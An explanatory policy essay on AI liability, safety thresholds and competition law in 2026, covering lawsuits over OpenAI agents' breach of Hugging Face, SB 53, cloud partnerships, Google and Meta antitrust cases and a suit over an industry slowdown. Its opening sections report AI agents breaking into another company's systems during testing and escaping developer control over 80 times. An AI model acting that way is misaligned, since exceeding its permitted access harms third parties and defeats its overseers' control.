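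Since January 2026, California law has prevented defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI on 29 September under the state's computer crime statute. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The computer crime statute still requires that the defendant acted knowingly. The 2026 rule also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is not Hugging Face, the company that was breached, so the court may have to decide whether the nonprofit can use the rule.

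California said the break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 mostly defines a critical safety incident by death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and the break-in caused nothing like that.

McCandlish of Anthropic blamed the 10^26 compute threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation. But lowering it to 10^25 would not by itself have obliged OpenAI to report anything, because the definition of an incident would have stayed the same. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, also used 10^26, but it counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this made a critical harm more likely. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

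OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law, but in August the company asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

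### California's suit and the case for liability

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which mentions AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without the usual safeguards in a flawed environment. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

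OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His first point may not help much in court, since OpenAI could have foreseen a danger that every major laboratory has identified.

People who favour use rules can cite the suit as support. A company ran software that broke into somebody else's computers, and the law on its conduct is the same whether the model took 10^24 FLOP to train or 10^27. Nobody has to count operations, and such a law won't become outdated as training gets cheaper. Howard wanted to make the people most responsible for a harm liable. That is simpler here than with a model that strangers have downloaded, because OpenAI both built and ran the models.

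The argument is mostly right for a harm of this size, provided the courts accept Bonta's case. Hugging Face noticed the attack, the attacker was easy to identify, and OpenAI can afford to pay. But the argument supports Chollet's view of caps better than his claim that the technology itself needs no regulation. The case is about how OpenAI tested experimental models, and if Bonta wins, a judge may tell the company how to isolate and monitor its models while it develops them.

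Liability also depends on detection, because a victim can't sue over an attack it doesn't notice. Even a victim that notices may not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, days later. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give detailed information about all the incidents.

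Congress could also weaken liability. ABC News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it. The article compares the likely dispute to the one over Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post.

Some harms are too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, which Sastry and colleagues gave as their reason for acting in advance. Jack Nelson, a security executive at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that the developers might be compared to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage. The owner didn't intend the tiger to hurt anyone but knew it could, and so is responsible. Since 2022, though, a federal act has prohibited most private individuals in the United States from keeping a tiger, even in a locked cage, so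 American law doesn't rely on lawsuits alone.

Legislators could fix the discovery problem without a compute threshold. Since 2003 California has required companies to tell residents when someone steals their unencrypted personal data, whatever the size of the database. A similar law could require anyone whose AI agents break into another organisation's computers to report it promptly. The incident would trigger the duty, so the law would apply equally to a start-up and to OpenAI.

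A duty to prevent break-ins is harder to write this way. Secure test environments and constant monitoring cost money before anything has gone wrong, and it would be unreasonable to require them of a student testing a small model on a laptop. As with compulsory capability tests, legislators would need a measure such as compute or spending to decide which developers the duty covers. OpenAI's proposal covers only frontier models, which SB 53 defines by their training compute.

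## Monopoly and provider conduct

Chollet also thought monopolistic behaviour by some providers of large language models might need rules. Competition law already covers such behaviour, but it doesn't forbid companies from being large. An enforcer usually has to show that a company with market power used it to keep rivals out, or that competitors agreed to limit competition among themselves.

No company has a monopoly on chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI compete, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot let anyone download strong models. Concern about monopoly is mostly about who controls what a company needs to train a model and reach customers.

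### Where market power comes from

Cost is the most obvious barrier. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) quotes an April 2024 estimate by Amodei of Anthropic that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that the figure would approach $5 or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, cost about $7 million, so a company can afford to cross the threshold without being able to match the leaders.

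Developers with money can't always get AI chips. In 2023 developers waited months to rent them, and one told reporters it was "literally not possible" without an existing contract or payment in advance. Amazon, Microsoft and Google design their own AI chips but only rent them out. Nvidia sells its chips, but its widely used CUDA software works only with them, which makes it hard to switch to another company's. Sastry and colleagues saw this concentrated supply as an advantage for regulators, but it also lets a few companies influence who can compete with them.

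Companies with popular products have an advantage in data and distribution. Developers have already used much of the public internet for training, but Meta can also train on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Google shows AI answers above its search results, and Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into its office software. A start-up with an equally good model still has to persuade people to seek it out.

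### The cloud partnerships

OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with the cost of computing by forming partnerships with the largest cloud companies. The FTC ordered the five companies involved to hand over documents in January 2024, and its staff published their findings a year later. They list these publicly reported sums:

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
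|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore returns to the investor as revenue, and Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested. One cloud company wrote internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the computers to someone else or use them itself.

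The staff had three concerns. A cloud company might give its partner's rivals less access to chips. The contracts make it hard for a developer to leave, and at least one prevented the developer from releasing a new model independently until it was on the partner's cloud. Finally, the cloud companies build competing models, and the partnerships let them see how their partners train models and how much money those partners make.

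One cloud company had said publicly that its investment and cloud contract were separate deals, but the FTC found documents suggesting that several companies saw them as linked. A better defence is that the partnerships gave the developers discounted computing and access to business customers. Without that support, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have become serious competitors to Google.

The FTC staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and British regulators had already closed their inquiries into both Anthropic partnerships. Ferguson voted to publish the report, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he told readers to skip the chapter on possible harms to competition, or to read it with "tremendous skepticism", because he thought a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support such speculation. However, Ferguson, who became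 the agency's chairman three days later, also wanted the FTC to make sure that the big technology companies did not control AI developers as a way to protect themselves from competition.

The best-known restriction has since weakened without a regulator's order. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, though OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

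### Google's search monopoly and Gemini

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. Google replied that people used its search engine because it was the best. Chatbots barely came up at the original trial, but in 2025 the Justice Department argued that Google could use the same strategy with Gemini, its AI assistant. Google was already paying Samsung to install Gemini on new phones.

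In September 2025, Mehta barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute Gemini, its search engine or the Chrome browser. Google may still pay for prominent placement, but in December Mehta limited default contracts to one year. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. An OpenAI executive had testified that access to Google's search index would help ChatGPT.

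Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. One reason for his caution was that AI companies had become stronger competitors to Google than any conventional search engine had been for decades. Google appealed in January 2026, arguing among other things that sharing data would endanger users' privacy. The Justice Department appealed the following month.

The Gemini restriction is close to what Chollet seems to have wanted. It addresses a specific way of excluding competitors and doesn't depend on Gemini's parameter count or training compute. It is also preventive, since Google did not have a monopoly in AI assistants when Mehta imposed it.

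### AI assistants in WhatsApp

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban other companies' general-purpose assistants from the software that connects businesses to WhatsApp. The ban took effect in January 2026, leaving only Meta AI. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored* (2026), people could previously use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke inside the app.

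The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) presents the Commission's preliminary view that WhatsApp is dominant among messaging apps in Europe and that Meta abused this position by withdrawing access it had given to rival AI assistants. In March Meta let the assistants back in for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee had the same effect as a ban. On 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days and to keep them in place until the investigation ends.

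Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta called the order overreach and said it would appeal. Meta objected that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free. This is a reasonable complaint about OpenAI but not about the makers of Luzia and Poke. The European Commission could still allow a fee in its final decision.

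If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the daily penalty could reach

$200 billion ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ $27 million

The main investigation is still open and has no deadline. The Commission acted early because a final decision may come too late to help a start-up that has lost its customers. Even so, almost eight months passed between Meta's change of terms and the order. Competition cases don't rely on a numerical threshold that becomes outdated, but they can be slow, and each usually deals with a single company.

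### Do size rules protect large companies?

Competition policy also matters to the dispute over thresholds, because safety rules could reduce competition. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A year later, according to 24/7 Wall St., he warned that the company's draft federal bill would hurt start-ups.

Sacks's charge depends on compliance being largely a fixed cost. Suppose a safety plan, tests and an outside audit cost $2 million a year. That would add 29% to the training costs of a company that spends $7 million on a run of 10^25 FLOP, but only 0.2% to those of a company that spends $1 billion on training.

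Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, describes AI companies with seven employees, most of whom have doctorates in computer science and none of whom have legal training. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, he says that writing an impact report would slow such a company substantially, whereas Meta or Google can hire many lawyers. His claim is plausible, but he gives no figures, and his firm profits when start-ups do well.

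Good figures for the cost of complying with a compute threshold are hard to find, partly because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, but there is more evidence on other kinds of rule. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the AI Act's requirements for a high-risk use would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, and that an outside check would add up to €7,500. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at up to €330,000. These are costs of regulating uses, the approach Chollet preferred, and they may be harder for a small company to bear than for a large one.

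The EU's data protection regulation is the best evidence that regulation can help large companies. The economist Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that, just after it took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. The market became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained relative to its competitors. But that regulation applies to small companies too, so a rule with a threshold high enough to exempt them should concentrate the market less.

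The lobbying record also casts some doubt on the charge that such rules mainly protect established companies, because more of those companies would presumably want them if that were true. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI at first opposed SB 53. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes another dispute, over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

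This doesn't completely clear Anthropic. A company that already does most of what a bill requires may gain when its competitors have to catch up, even if it sincerely believes in the rule. Amodei replied to Sacks in 2025 that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed to Anthropic's support for the revenue test in SB 53, which spares smaller companies the heavier duties. The charge of capture is therefore much stronger against a low threshold with no other condition than against SB 53.

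### Revenue and spending as alternatives

If legislators insist on exempting start-ups, a16z would rather they used revenue than compute or training cost. Appenzeller calls any fixed compute figure "a time bomb", because faster chips will eventually let a hobbyist exceed it. He says that an Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10^15 operations per second, a thousand times as many as an AI chip of ten years earlier. At that speed, reaching 10^25 takes

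10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 79 years

If chips became another thousand times faster, it would take 29 days. So the time bomb is real, but on his own figures it would take around ten years to go off for someone with a single chip. It might take longer, because part of the past gain in speed came from using shorter, less precise numbers. Start-ups that can rent thousands of chips will reach the threshold much sooner.

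Appenzeller objects to measuring the whole history of a model because many start-ups adapt an open model and may not know how much compute or money its original developer used. A company knows its own revenue, however, and one with at least $500 million in revenue can generally afford lawyers. If compliance cost $2 million a year, that would be at most 0.4% of its revenue.

Revenue tests suit a16z's interests, since a company in its portfolio can raise a lot of money and train a very large model before it sells anything. The firm isn't fully satisfied even with SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, because one company with few employees reached that annual rate in about 15 months.

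A revenue test can miss a dangerous model that has no customers yet. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. It could have trained a model with well over 10^26 FLOP and remained exempt from SB 53's heavier duties. A test based on research spending, such as SB 27's threshold of $1 billion a year, would cover such a company once it spent that much.

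The AI Futures Project, which advised on SB 27, has no competing model to sell, but it has its own reason to support a spending test. It wants to slow frontier AI development, and the test offers a way to do that without restricting small companies. Accountants can check spending more easily than a model's danger, although a developer could try to classify some research spending as something else. Imposing the heavier duties on companies that exceed either a revenue or a spending threshold would cover both established sellers and rich laboratories with nothing to sell.

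### The lawsuit over slowing AI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and put more effort into safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies unlawfully agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition.

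The suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint cites no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The complaint calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and it doesn't allege that the safety concerns are false.

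Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow government waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then said that its work with the other two laboratories, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Their argument gives companies a reason to avoid asking publicly whether a safety plan is legal.

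*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. Their most natural defence is that a social media post agreeing with an essay is not a commitment to other companies. The suit is at an early stage, and the plaintiffs will also have to show that subscribers lost something. The plaintiffs want triple damages, so even a small loss per subscriber could be expensive for the companies. If ten million subscribers each lost $6 of value, the companies would owe $180 million.

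Good intentions would be a weak defence if the plaintiffs could prove an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by saying that competition itself is dangerous. Sharing details of a security flaw or developing a common safety test is much easier to defend than agreeing to delay better models.

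### The debate over a waiver

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rely on a distinction of this kind. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. One expert pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred to regulate frontier AI directly, arguing that its developers had shown they would not keep it safe on their own.

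In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests, and points to several existing legal routes. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks.

The companies' request for an antitrust exemption has had little success in Washington. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt in the Senate to create one, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls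 for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, the administration was accusing the companies of trying to protect themselves from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Trump had said that the regulation they wanted would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

The suspicion is reasonable, because a private agreement on pace would let the leading companies decide how hard to compete, with no outsider checking whether safety was the real reason. But if each company is afraid to slow down alone, and competition law stops them from agreeing to slow down together, only a government can impose a common limit. SB 27's cap on research computing would impose one without any agreement between companies. American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly lobby for such a law, even if the law would reduce competition.
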